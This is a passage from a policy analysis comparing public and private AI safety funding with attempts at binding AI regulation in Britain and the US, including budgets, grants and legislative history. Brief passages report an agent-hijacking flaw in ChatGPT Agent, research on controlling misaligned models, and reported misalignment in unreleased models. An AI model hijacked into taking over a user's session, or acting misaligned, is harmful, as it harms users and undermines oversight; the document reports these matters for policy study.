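The institute also pays outside researchers. It says its grants total more than £15 million, and many of them go to alignment research through the Alignment Project, a fund it launched in July 2025 with partners including Anthropic and Amazon. The UK government has announced a separate £5 million Challenge Fund, which offers up to £200,000 per project for work on problems such as preventing AI misuse and protecting critical systems from failure.

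These sums are useful to university researchers, but £15 million is less than a quarter of the institute's budget for a single year. It is also far below the $100 million training cost above which SB 1047 would have covered a model.

The grants also reach scientists who would never work for the government and can support ideas that companies have no commercial reason to pursue. The grants' effect on safety is hard to measure, because a good alignment result may take years to reach a product, and no developer has to use it.

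### From "safety" to "security"

On 14 February 2025 Labour's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In its press release, DSIT (2025) called the change a "reset". Ministers wanted the institute to focus on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and no longer on bias or freedom of speech.

People worried about AI escaping human control lost less than the institute's new name suggests. In DSIT's *Letter AI Security Institute*, Kyle told Parliament that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. The institute still studies alignment, how to control somewhat misaligned models, and whether a model could copy itself or do its own AI research. It also kept some research on AI's effects on society, including how AI systems might influence people's opinions.

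The change mattered more for people worried about discrimination. The institute had originally planned to test for bias, among other things, and in 2026 a parliamentary committee found that AI posed particularly acute risks to ethnic minorities. Ministers had narrowed the institute's mission with an announcement, without needing a vote in Parliament.

### Three prime ministers and no AI bill

The binding law made much less progress over the same period.

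| | Safety institute | Binding AI law |
|---|---|---|
| **Sunak, to July 2024** | Created from a £100 million taskforce | No bill |
| **Starmer, July 2024 to July 2026** | Renamed; £66 million, then £60 million a year planned | Promised, then postponed |
| **Burnham, from July 2026** | An extra £120 million | International principles first; no timetable |

In late 2023 Michelle Donelan, Sunak's technology secretary, told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that she did not expect an AI bill in that session of Parliament. Labour then promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models.

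By October 2025 the UK government had not begun its consultation. A witness told a parliamentary committee that, if rumours were right, the consultation had been delayed until the following year. The witness also complained that the planned bill was too narrow. The government had described its scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's", so the bill might not have covered systems such as ChatGPT.

Ministers also declined to strengthen the institute. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government would give it statutory powers, and the minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems where people use them (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). In October a member of the House of Lords asked whether the institute would get binding regulatory functions, and Baroness Lloyd began her answer by describing its commitment to rigorous research (Parallel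 Parliament, 2025).

Pressure for a law grew during 2026. In May the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds pointed out that the institute's testing had not stopped xAI's chatbot Grok from producing more than 3 million sexualised images. She asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach, in an exchange published by Westminster Brief. In September, speakers at an event in Parliament called for licences for advanced AI and a legal basis for the institute, according to *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say* (Figueiredo, 2026).

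A week later, on 14 September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for a comprehensive AI law. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), drew on more than 70 written submissions and ten hearings. The committee wanted to ban the most dangerous uses of AI, require advance approval for some high-risk systems, and create a regulator with power to punish companies. Its summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), notes that British regulators cannot test models before their release or stop a release that they think poses an unacceptable risk.

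Labour and the committee both wanted an AI bill, but they differed widely on what it should cover. Labour had promised rules for a handful of frontier developers, while the committee also wanted to cover facial recognition, the profiling of prisoners and software that flags workers for discipline. A broader bill can attract more supporters, but it also affects many more companies and public bodies, which gives more people a reason to oppose it or ask for exemptions.

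### The claim that Britain had already banned superintelligence

Burnham's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, argued against legislating at Labour's 2026 conference because, he said, Britain had effectively banned superintelligence already. It lacked the necessary energy and data centres, he argued, and copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He was not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026).

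John Buyers, a lawyer who specialises in AI, said Narayan had overstated the law. A developer that trains a model on copyrighted work without permission risks a lawsuit from the owners, but it usually commits no crime. It can also buy licences, or train the model in another country. Getty Images, a photo agency, sued the developer Stability AI in Britain for copying its pictures, but dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training happened there.

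Even if copyright law did stop all frontier training in Britain, it would do little for public safety. British people and companies use models trained in the United States and China, and an AI agent trained abroad can still attack a British computer. Narayan's argument is a reason to think a ban on training in Britain would change little, but it does not count against a rule on which models companies may sell there.

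### Burnham puts international principles first

In September 2026 Britain had not signed a Finnish-led declaration calling for human control of AI and mandatory measures before a model's release, according to *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* (Wingate, 2026). Burnham later made human control his own main principle, telling a parliamentary committee on 30 November that humans must always keep control of AI. He also said he would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact".

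*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four principles for the proposed compact. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should report risks and incidents, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risk, and AI should serve good purposes. These principles are mostly about disclosure and testing. None would clearly let a government stop a release, although the first could grow into such a power.

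Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that when a committee member asked about a British AI bill, Burnham indicated that international principles should come first. The G20 leaders would not meet to agree the compact until November 2027, though he accepted that governments might need to act sooner. A separate cyber security bill, already going through Parliament, would require essential services and data centres to report serious attacks within 24 hours, but Burnham acknowledged that it did not fully deal with AI.

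There is a reasonable case for this order. Most leading developers are American, Britain is a fairly small market, and a company could respond to a strict British law by withholding its newest models. Common standards across countries would weaken that threat. The Trump administration had also criticised European AI rules, so a British law might have caused trouble with an important ally.

California passed SB 53 without waiting for Congress, and developers did not leave the state. A British law requiring similar disclosures would probably not drive them away either. The G20 works by consensus, and President Trump opposes outside control of AI, so if Britain waits for a compact that both he and China will accept, it may wait a long time or get a very weak one.

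The institute may have crowded out the bill by letting ministers show that they were doing something, and Baroness Lloyd's answer fits that explanation. But governments had other reasons to delay, including their hopes that AI would bring economic growth, and Sunak might not have passed a law even without an institute. Internal advice on the postponed bill would be much better evidence than Lloyd's answer, particularly if officials had argued that voluntary testing made the bill unnecessary.

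### The American institute loses the word "safety"

The Biden administration announced its own AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards and does not regulate companies. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to their major new models before release.

The institute survived when Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025. In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its purpose changed more than that of its British counterpart. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas:

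- Spreading the use of AI through the American economy.
- Encouraging other countries to adopt American AI.
- Tracking competition with China.
- Helping companies to deploy American AI securely.
- Protecting American AI from adversaries.

Tests for secure deployment can still uncover dangerous behaviour, but loss of control is not on the list. The first two areas also give CAISI an interest in American AI selling well, which may make it harder for CAISI to publish bad news about American products.

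CAISI has far less money than the British institute. For the 2026 fiscal year, Congress set aside "no less than" $55 million for all of NIST's AI work, and "up to" $10 million of it for CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ, so NIST could have given CAISI less than $10 million. Members of Congress who wanted more money for the centre also put its share at $10 million in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), although Granted AI's *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire* describes the whole $55 million as CAISI's budget.

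| | Britain's institute | US institute |
|---|---|---|
| **At the start** | £100 million for the taskforce | Up to $10 million for 2024 |
| **2025–26** | £66 million | Up to $10 million |
| **2026–27** | £60 million planned | $28 million requested |
| **Later years** | £60 million a year planned to 2029/30, plus £120 million over an unstated period | Nothing settled |

The British institute's £66 million is roughly eight times CAISI's budget at recent exchange rates. If a technical employee costs $250,000 a year including overheads, $10 million pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for computing power. Trump's AI Action Plan gave CAISI 17 tasks, by Granted AI's count.

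An agency can get much more from Congress than the administration requested and still have little extra to spend on its own research, as happened to NIST as a whole in 2026. The administration wanted to cut NIST's budget by about $628 million, to $831.9 million, according to NIST (2025). Congress gave it $1.85 billion, but much of that was for local projects chosen by members of Congress. Funding for NIST's laboratories fell slightly, from $857.2 million to $843.9 million, according to a budget presentation by NIST (2026).

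For 2027 the Trump administration asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million while cutting the laboratories' budget to $729.2 million. It said the increase would speed up innovation and help American AI dominate foreign competitors, and the part for testing risks could be quite small.

Attempts to give the US institute a basis in law have failed so far. In 2024, House and Senate committees approved bills to do this, but Congress passed neither. The federal framework that House members drafted in June 2026 would have authorised $100 million a year. Because no law defines the institute's mission, a commerce secretary can change its purpose as easily as Lutnick changed its name.

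### Why the institutes were easy to create

The sums were too small to provoke much of a fight over money. In 2025/26, Britain's main research funding agency received £8.8 billion, more than 130 times as much as the AI Security Institute. The national weather service received nearly five times as much as the institute, which costs each British resident about a pound a year.

Developers also had no strong reason to object to a body that could not block their products, and they could benefit from its work. Testing whether a model can help someone build a nuclear or biological weapon may require secret information, and DSIT argued in 2023 that only governments could run such tests. A company that cooperates gets free expert testing and can tell customers and legislators that the government has examined its model.

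In the United States, some AI companies went beyond cooperation and signed a letter supporting more money for NIST, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group that organised it. In Britain, OpenAI and Anthropic offered a new government laboratory on biological threats up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The laboratory is also to receive £100 million of public money. Credits cost a company much less than their face value, and they may win it a future customer. Even so, neither company seems likely to make a similar gift to an agency that could take its models off the market.

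National security also appealed to politicians who disliked AI regulation. Voters and legislators who disagree about bias or free speech can usually agree that terrorists should not get help with weapons. In 2025, Britain's Labour government and the Trump administration moved their institutes towards security within five months of each other. The change probably helped protect the American institute in particular, since the administration was cutting other work associated with Biden.

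### What the findings have changed

The best documented effects are repairs to companies' safeguards. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer. An attacker who combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent could take control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. It also said it had improved its safeguards against biological misuse using more than a dozen reports of weaknesses from British testers.

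These are real improvements in safety that no law required, but OpenAI had every reason to make them, since the flaws would have harmed its own customers and the repairs took little effort. A voluntary arrangement is most likely to fail when an institute finds a problem that would take six months to fix while a rival is about to release a competing model, and these repairs don't show what would happen then.

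The institute's influence on government is harder to judge. On 29 November 2026, the day before Burnham announced his principles, it told him in a letter that AI capabilities might advance faster than people's ability to control them, though it was "highly uncertain" about this. It also warned that existing safety methods had "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham read parts of the letter to the committee and said that his intervention had come partly from the institute, according to the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

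The letter probably changed little, because it arrived so late. Burnham had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda, and he had spoken to Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis the day before the institute sent it. Still, he could get advice from public employees who had tested the models themselves, which no British prime minister could have done in early 2023. So far that advice has contributed to a speech and a diplomatic plan, but not to a new rule for developers.

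### The weakness of voluntary access

Because companies choose to cooperate, they can set the terms. In a February 2025 statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), the British government said it needed to test models "wherever they come from". It can download and test an open-weight Chinese model without permission, but it needs the developer's permission to test a closed model before release.

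Liam Byrne, a Labour MP, told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence about how the company used AI to keep AI safe. Some redactions protect trade secrets or details that would help attackers, but outsiders cannot easily tell these from redactions that hide embarrassing results. An institute may also worry that objecting too strongly would put its access to the next model at risk.

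A possible objection to giving the institute legal powers is that companies would tell it less. At present, an engineer can describe a problem to government scientists without expecting a fine, and the institute can hire people who want to do research rather than enforce rules. Ministers would be wise to keep these advantages.

They could do so by dividing the work. In British aviation, one body investigates accidents and another regulates airlines, so that people will speak more openly to the investigators. Parliament could give the institute a legal right to test models before their release, and leave any decision to block a model to a separate regulator like the one the human rights committee proposed. In its reply to that committee on 20 November, the government stressed the role of Britain's existing regulators, none of which can block a model's release on safety grounds.

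## Private money for AI safety research

Donors can pay for AI safety work without a legislature's approval, so they avoid most of the obstacles that stopped SB 1047 and delayed Britain's AI bill. Private funding has also grown larger than the public budgets. In August 2026 the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $352 million to AI safety, more than four times the £60 million Britain had planned to give its AI Security Institute for the year.

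### What donors and companies spend

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest funder. Most of its money has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2024 it committed $168 million to technical safety research, security and building up the field, and in 2025 it committed $351 million. It was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) gives a 2025 total of over $1 billion, but that covers all of Coefficient Giving's causes, including global health.

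A commitment is a decision to pay, often over several years. Coefficient Giving's latest grant to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI models that may be misaligned, is for more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is due to get $68 million over three years.

Other foundations committed roughly $150 million in 2025 and may commit about $500 million in 2026. The 2026 figure is uncertain because most of it depends on Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. Longview's published total rose by about $177 million in the first half of the year, and it may not keep up that pace. Funders also give through one another, so these figures may count some of the money twice.

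The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, held about $167 billion in assets at the end of 2025, nearly all in OpenAI. It gave away about $41 million that year, before its AI safety programme began, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). In December, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) that the foundation had approved $1 billion of grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars.

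Much of that is for medicine. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for health data alone. The foundation's AI resilience programme was finalising over $130 million of grants earlier in 2026, according to Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI*, but that money covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and research on young people as well as AI model safety.

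Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. Fortune (2026) cited an estimate of $3.7 billion each, which would make the pledge worth about $21 billion, and the company's value has risen a lot since. Staff have pledged shares "worth billions", which the company matches, according to NDTV. But neither group has promised a particular sum for AI safety, and Fortune (2026) reported that some AI workers give to campaigns against factory farming. Some of the pledged money may also pass through Coefficient Giving, so adding the pledges to its total could count the same money twice. Tuna told Stanford PACS that Coefficient Giving directed over $200 million in 2025 from donors other than herself and Moskovitz.

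The largest gap is spending on the companies' own safety teams, for which there are no comparable public figures. OpenAI describes its safety work as "tightly integrated" with building and deploying models, so even the company might struggle to separate the two budgets. The sums could be large. Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security, and if each costs $1 million a year in pay and computing power, that move alone would represent more than $100 million a year in spending.

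The companies give much less to outside researchers. The AI Safety Fund, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies support, has had just over $10 million since late 2023, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

| Source | Committed in 2025 | Committed or expected in 2026 | Pledged for later |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coefficient Giving** | $351 million | Over $1 billion | No fixed sum |
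| **Other foundations** | About $150 million | About $500 million | Not counted |
| **OpenAI Foundation** | None for AI safety | Over $130 million, shared with other causes | $25 billion for AI resilience and medicine |
| **Anthropic's founders and staff** | Unknown | Unknown | Tens of billions, for any cause |
| **Companies' own teams** | Unpublished | Unpublished | – |

The commitments come to about $500 million for 2025 and $1.63 billion for 2026. If the average grant pays out evenly over two years, donors spent half of each sum in 2026, for a total of about $1.1 billion. That is probably the best available estimate of yearly private spending outside the companies, though it could be wrong by several hundred million dollars. It leaves out government grants and election spending.

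### Fifteen cents for every $100

The four American technology companies with the largest data centre budgets planned to spend about $750 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026. After their summer results, Amazon expected to spend $220 billion, Alphabet $195–205 billion and Meta $130–145 billion, according to EMARKETER's *Big Tech’s AI spending spree lives or dies on enterprise demand*. Microsoft planned about $190 billion, CoStar reported. Taking the middle of each range:

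$220bn + $200bn + $137.5bn + $190bn = $747.5bn

$1.1bn ÷ $747.5bn ≈ 0.15%

Donors therefore spend about 15 cents on AI safety for every $100 these companies invest. The figure is about 22 cents if it is based on the $1.63 billion of commitments instead.

The ratio is useful for judging whether safety funding keeps up with the industry. In the spring, the high end of the four companies' combined spending plans was $725 billion, according to The Wealth Advisor's *'Magnificent 7' Earnings Rush Reveals AI Spending Surge* (2026). By summer it was $760 billion. That one-quarter increase of $35 billion was more than 30 times what donors spend on safety in a year. The ratio also helps explain why companies don't object to safety funding, which is far too small to compete with them for chips or electricity.

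But the ratio is a poor guide to how much safety research is enough. Data centres are expensive because they contain huge numbers of chips, many of which serve existing customers rather than train more dangerous models. Research money goes mostly to salaries, and a single good result can be applied to every model. The ratio would also improve if the companies cancelled half their data centres, even if donors funded no more research.

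The numerator omits the companies' own safety teams, and the denominator omits their spending on researchers who make models more capable. Comparing the staff and computing power that each leading developer gives to safety and to capabilities would be much more informative, but companies would have to publish the figures.

### Can the field use more money?

Far more money may be coming. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that share sales by Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, told Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that giving away 10 per cent of those assets each year would add almost $40 billion to annual American giving.

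Anthropic has since sold its shares, but OpenAI has put off its sale. In *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy*, Geneva Global also expects the new donors to pay out closer to the minimum, as earlier ones did. American law generally requires private foundations to pay out at least 5 per cent a year, and at that rate the same assets would produce about $18.5 billion a year. AI safety would get only part of that, but a tenth would exceed everything donors spend on it now.

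Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* describes a widely shared worry that money will arrive faster than anyone can use it. The limit could be a shortage of researchers, computing power, access to models or worthwhile projects.

The best evidence suggests that the main constraint is a shortage of people. Coefficient Giving says that there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that "the main thing preventing us from scaling our impact is staff time". It is hiring, which gives it some reason to say this, but its behaviour is consistent with the claim. It has encouraged grantees to pay higher salaries, which would be unnecessary if good researchers were plentiful, and it has cut the time its staff spend on each decision. It approved $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation.

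Smaller funders have also lacked people who can judge proposals. FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* says that the research nonprofit could consider only researchers nominated by trusted experts, because of "limited evaluation capacity". FAR.AI wrote this before its donor, Open Philanthropy, changed its name, so the shortage is not new.

Suppose the field employs 1,000 researchers at a cost of $300,000 each, and donors double its budget to $600 million. If the field can find only 200 more good researchers that year, spending per researcher rises to $500,000. The extra money still buys computing power and may persuade people to stay, but it doesn't double the amount of research done.

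Some hiring also just moves researchers between organisations. Coefficient Giving gave its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at Britain's AI Security Institute. It also wants staff at frontier companies to start new safety projects. Irving may well achieve more with that much money, but hiring a researcher from a government institute or a company's safety team does not add anyone to the field. Berger told Smith that government institutes have struggled to keep their staff.

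Computing power is a less serious limit, because donors can buy it. Britain's Alignment Project has grown to £27 million and pays for computing power as well as salaries for its first 60 grantees, according to the AI Security Institute. Companies sometimes donate computing power. Thinking Machines Lab offers up to $50,000 in credits per project (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026), which is enough for small experiments on open-weight models but not for training models near the frontier.

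Donors cannot, however, buy researchers access to a model if its developer refuses. OpenAI concedes that independent researchers often find it difficult to do work that requires frontier models and a lot of computing power. A law could require developers to give outsiders access, and such a restriction would make safety funding more useful.

### OpenAI's promise of 20 per cent

The clearest example of a private commitment that nobody could enforce dates from July 2023, when OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team that would try to solve the main technical problems of controlling superintelligence within four years. The company promised the team 20 per cent of its computing power, as Shapira noted that month in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, though the promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist,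 would help lead the team.

Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it never got anything close to that. It received a much smaller share of the ordinary computing budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Tech Brew cites a later New Yorker report that the share was about 1 to 2 per cent, on the company's oldest hardware. OpenAI broke up the team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it.

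The promise was also too vague to check. One of Fortune's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or very little at first and most of it in the final year. Even 20 per cent in each year would have been a shrinking share of OpenAI's computing power, because the promise was tied to what the company had in 2023. If that power doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be 2.5 per cent of the total three years later.

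OpenAI had made the promise to its employees and the public, and neither could force the company to keep it. The employees could complain or resign, but the company controlled their budget. An outside grant is somewhat safer, because the recipient has a contract and usually has the money in its own bank account. Under SB 53, if a company promised safety research a share of its computing power in its published safety plan, California could fine it for breaking the plan. But the fine would be small, and the company could change the plan first.

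According to Mowshowitz's blog thezvi, Sam Altman told the journalist Alex Heath in 2026 that OpenAI had slowed its training because unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", and that it had "shifted a lot of compute". Outsiders could confirm such a statement only by seeing how the company allocates its chips.

### Who pays for independent research

Safety funding has opponents too, though they mostly object to the donors, not the research. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics thought this pushed lawmakers to focus on remote catastrophes instead of present harms, and to favour rules that might suit the leading companies. Smith writes that Coefficient Giving's roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar, have made it a target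 for people in the industry who think safety fears are overstated. The movement's reputation also suffered when its most famous donor, the cryptocurrency executive Sam Bankman-Fried, went to prison for fraud.

A donor who pays for an official's adviser has influence that voters didn't grant, even if the adviser is excellent. Companies also supply legislators with expertise, and they have far more money than safety donors. Such influence is a good reason to make all these arrangements public, more than to end only those that safety donors fund.

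Berger argues that philanthropy suits causes that have a strong ethical case but lack majority support and paying customers. That may be true of shrimp welfare, which Coefficient Giving also supports, but it is a puzzling defence of AI safety, since polls find that most Americans already want more caution. His better argument, which he made to Smith, is that donors can build expertise before governments are ready to regulate, and that "you don't necessarily want" companies regulating themselves. Olson's free-rider problem also supports this argument.

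The more serious worry is that those who fund scrutiny of AI companies may also profit from them. Redwood Research helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack after OpenAI asked for outside analysts. Redwood's main funder, Coefficient Giving, may receive a lot of money from people who own shares in Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, though Berger told Smith that he had "basically no idea" what to expect. Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on what those companies are worth. A damaging report on Anthropic could shrink the next round of grants in a way that one on OpenAI might not. The OpenAI Foundation has the same conflict more directly, since it funds independent testing and evaluations and would lose money if the tests hurt OpenAI.

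Berger replies that Coefficient Giving is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and has no personal stake in the rivalry. Most of its money so far has come from a Facebook fortune. But its independence from Anthropic will weaken if Anthropic's staff become its main donors.

OpenAI instead replies that it keeps out of the decisions. It said its £5.6 million for the Alignment Project would not affect which projects were chosen, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*, and the British institute oversees the selection. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026) reported that when OpenAI gave $2 million for research on children and AI in November 2026, the research teams kept control of their conclusions and agreed to publish negative findings.

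These rules protect a study once it has begun, but they have much less effect on which studies are started. A company may fund work on how models deceive their users, which helps it build better products, but never fund work on whether governments should block its next release. Researchers who hope for another grant may avoid that question without anyone telling them to.

Reviews of drug trials have repeatedly found more favourable results when a manufacturer paid. There is no good evidence yet of a similar bias in AI safety research, but researchers could test for one by checking whether company-funded and independent evaluators reach different conclusions about the same model. Until then, the best safeguard is probably to have several donors with different interests, including governments, so that a researcher who loses one grant can apply for another.

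## Why the measures fared differently

Safety funding has mostly gone ahead, while restrictions on AI have mostly failed or been reduced to disclosure laws. The table lists the main cases, including several exceptions.

| Measure | Lever | Who bore the cost | Who organised against it | Outcome | How much survived | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 1047** | Restriction | Largest developers | Developers, investors, trade associations | Vetoed | Release ban, without its own regulator | Never became law |
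| **SB 53** | Disclosure law | Large developers, lightly | Technology lobbyists | Law | Most reporting duties | In force since January 2026; Congress could override it |
| **RAISE Act** | Restriction, then disclosure law | Large developers | Technology lobbyists | Law after a rewrite | Reporting duties, no release ban | Starts January 2027; Congress could override it |
| **Local data centre limits** | Restriction | Data centre companies | Supporters of local projects | Won 40 of 41 votes | All | Too recent to judge |
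| **Calls for a ban or slowdown** | Restriction | Frontier developers | Meta, some investors, the White House | No law | A voluntary accord and one six-week delay | Companies can withdraw |
| **British institute** | Safety funding | Taxpayers | Nobody prominent | £66 million in 2025/26 | Nearly all; ministers dropped work on bias | Three prime ministers so far |
| **US institute** | Safety funding | Taxpayers | Nobody prominent | About $10 million a year | Testing, with a narrower purpose | Two new names, no permanent head |
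| **Coefficient Giving's grants** | Safety funding | Donors | Critics of the donors | Over $1 billion expected in 2026 | All | As long as donors keep giving |
| **OpenAI's superalignment team** | Safety funding | OpenAI | Nobody outside the company | Closed | Far less than the promised computing power | Ten months |

Nine cases are too few to separate several explanations statistically. They also influenced one another, since Governor Hochul based her rewrite of the RAISE Act on California's law. The exceptions can still show where an explanation fails.

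### Concentrated costs

A restriction takes something from a few companies that can fight back, while taxpayers hardly notice a small grant. The best evidence that this matters comes from August 2024, when OpenAI agreed to let the US institute test its models but opposed SB 1047. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, draws the same contrast for the industry as a whole. OpenAI faced the same competitors and public mood in both cases, but only the bill could have stopped it from releasing a model.

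Safety funding can also fail when one company has to pay for it. OpenAI bore the whole cost of its superalignment promise and delivered a small part of it. If Congress funded safety research with a 1 per cent levy on the roughly $750 billion that the four largest technology companies planned to invest in 2026, the levy would raise about $7.5 billion, nearly seven times what donors spend in a year. The companies would probably fight the levy as hard as they fought SB 1047, even though it would not forbid anything.

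The data centre votes fit less well, because a few companies also bear much of the cost of those limits. But the neighbours organised too, as Wilson's grid predicts. And a developer that loses a vote loses only one site, whereas it could not have escaped SB 1047 by moving.

This explanation also doesn't easily account for the company leaders who asked for limits in 2026, since their own companies would bear the cost. They may worry less about a cost that their rivals share. A 90-day wait for everyone keeps the companies in the same order, which helps whoever is ahead and may be one reason Meta objected. So a company's opposition probably depends on how a rule affects its competitive position as well as on what the rule costs.

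### Public attention

Culpepper's account of quiet politics predicts that business loses more often when voters care about an issue, and the data centre votes support this. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta 2026) counts 17 full or partial bans and three six-month moratoriums among the measures that passed. Voters also rejected 13 measures that would have helped data centres or expressed support for them, and they had favoured limits in all six local votes earlier in the year. Nine of the 40 results in November had no legal force, but the votes still produced far more binding restrictions than the state legislatures passed.

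It is hard to tell how much of this was due to attention, because people noticed data centres in the same places where they expected them to raise their power bills. AI in general also got enormous attention in the autumn of 2026, and Congress still passed no limits. Press coverage evidently isn't enough if few voters will change their vote over the issue.

Low attention may help a small grant pass, but it also leaves the recipient with few defenders. Although the US institute had no organised enemies and OpenAI had asked policymakers to give it more money, the institute has weakened, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and the head of the parent agency has filled in since.

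The institute also stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the institute's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some people think this could bring the institute more influence and money, while critics fear officials will soften its findings to please the industry. Its latest name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, doesn't mention safety or security. Concentrated costs don't explain any of this, because the institute cost the companies almost nothing. It seems to have lacked supporters willing to make trouble for a government that neglected it.

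### Small grants and sweeping rules

Comparing a $10 million budget with a rule for a whole industry is somewhat unfair. A fairer comparison would include large grants and small restrictions, and small restrictions do fairly well. SB 53 passed with a maximum fine of $1 million, and voters in Maine approved moratoriums lasting only six months.

There are few large public grants to compare them with. In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously to give the US institute a basis in law and up to $20 million a year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called that sum insufficient and proposed $100 million, but he withdrew the amendment, which put off a decision on the larger sum. The chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted more money but did not want to "undermine future progress on the bill".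 Obernolte said that nobody yet knew the right figure, so the hesitation may have been partly technical.

Size therefore probably explains much of the gap between funding and restriction. Neither Congress nor the British Parliament seems to have voted on a safety research budget of billions, so nobody knows whether one would be easier to pass than a release ban.

### Security

A focus on security probably helped the national institutes keep political support. When Howard Lutnick renamed the American institute in 2025, he complained that others had used national security as a guise for "censorship and regulations". Less than a year later, after Anthropic announced its hacking model Mythos, the administration put the same institute in charge of reviewing new models, as Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes.

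But security fears also made restriction more acceptable, as the export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 showed. Those fears did little to increase the institute's budget, which was still $10 million a year in November.

Security can also be an argument against having any rules. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025) criticises what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country becomes safer by removing safeguards to beat its rivals to advanced AI. Appeals to security therefore seem to affect which risks governments take seriously more than whether they fund safety or restrict development.

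Of the four explanations, concentrated costs and size account for most of the outcomes in the table. Attention mainly helps explain what happened with data centres and why the US institute lacked defenders.

### Can funding crowd out restriction?

Even if funding is easier to pass, it could make a later restriction harder to pass by making the problem seem dealt with. The best experiments on this kind of crowding out concern climate policy, including six that David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein published in 2019. In *The Hidden Cost of Nudging*, they recall the economist Richard Thaler noticing that the only source for the crowding-out claim was a newspaper opinion piece Loewenstein had co-written.

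In one experiment, people were asked to imagine that they were policymakers. Some could adopt a carbon tax of $40 a ton or do nothing. Others could also adopt a nudge, with or without the tax, that enrolled households in a green energy plan unless they opted out. Later experiments varied only which policy people decided on first.

| Experiment | People compared | Support for the tax alone, or asked first | Support with the nudge available, or asked first |
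|---|---|---|---|
| **First test** | 201 | 70% | 55% |
| **Repeat** | 401 | 72% | 63% |
| **Repeat, stressing the tax's cost** | 399 | 46% | 38% |
| **Green energy nudge** | 402 | 45% | 26% |
| **Retirement savings nudge** | 400 | 44% | 44% |
| **Order changed** | 409 | 61% | 43% |
| **Order changed, policy school alumni** | 321 | 76% | 59% |

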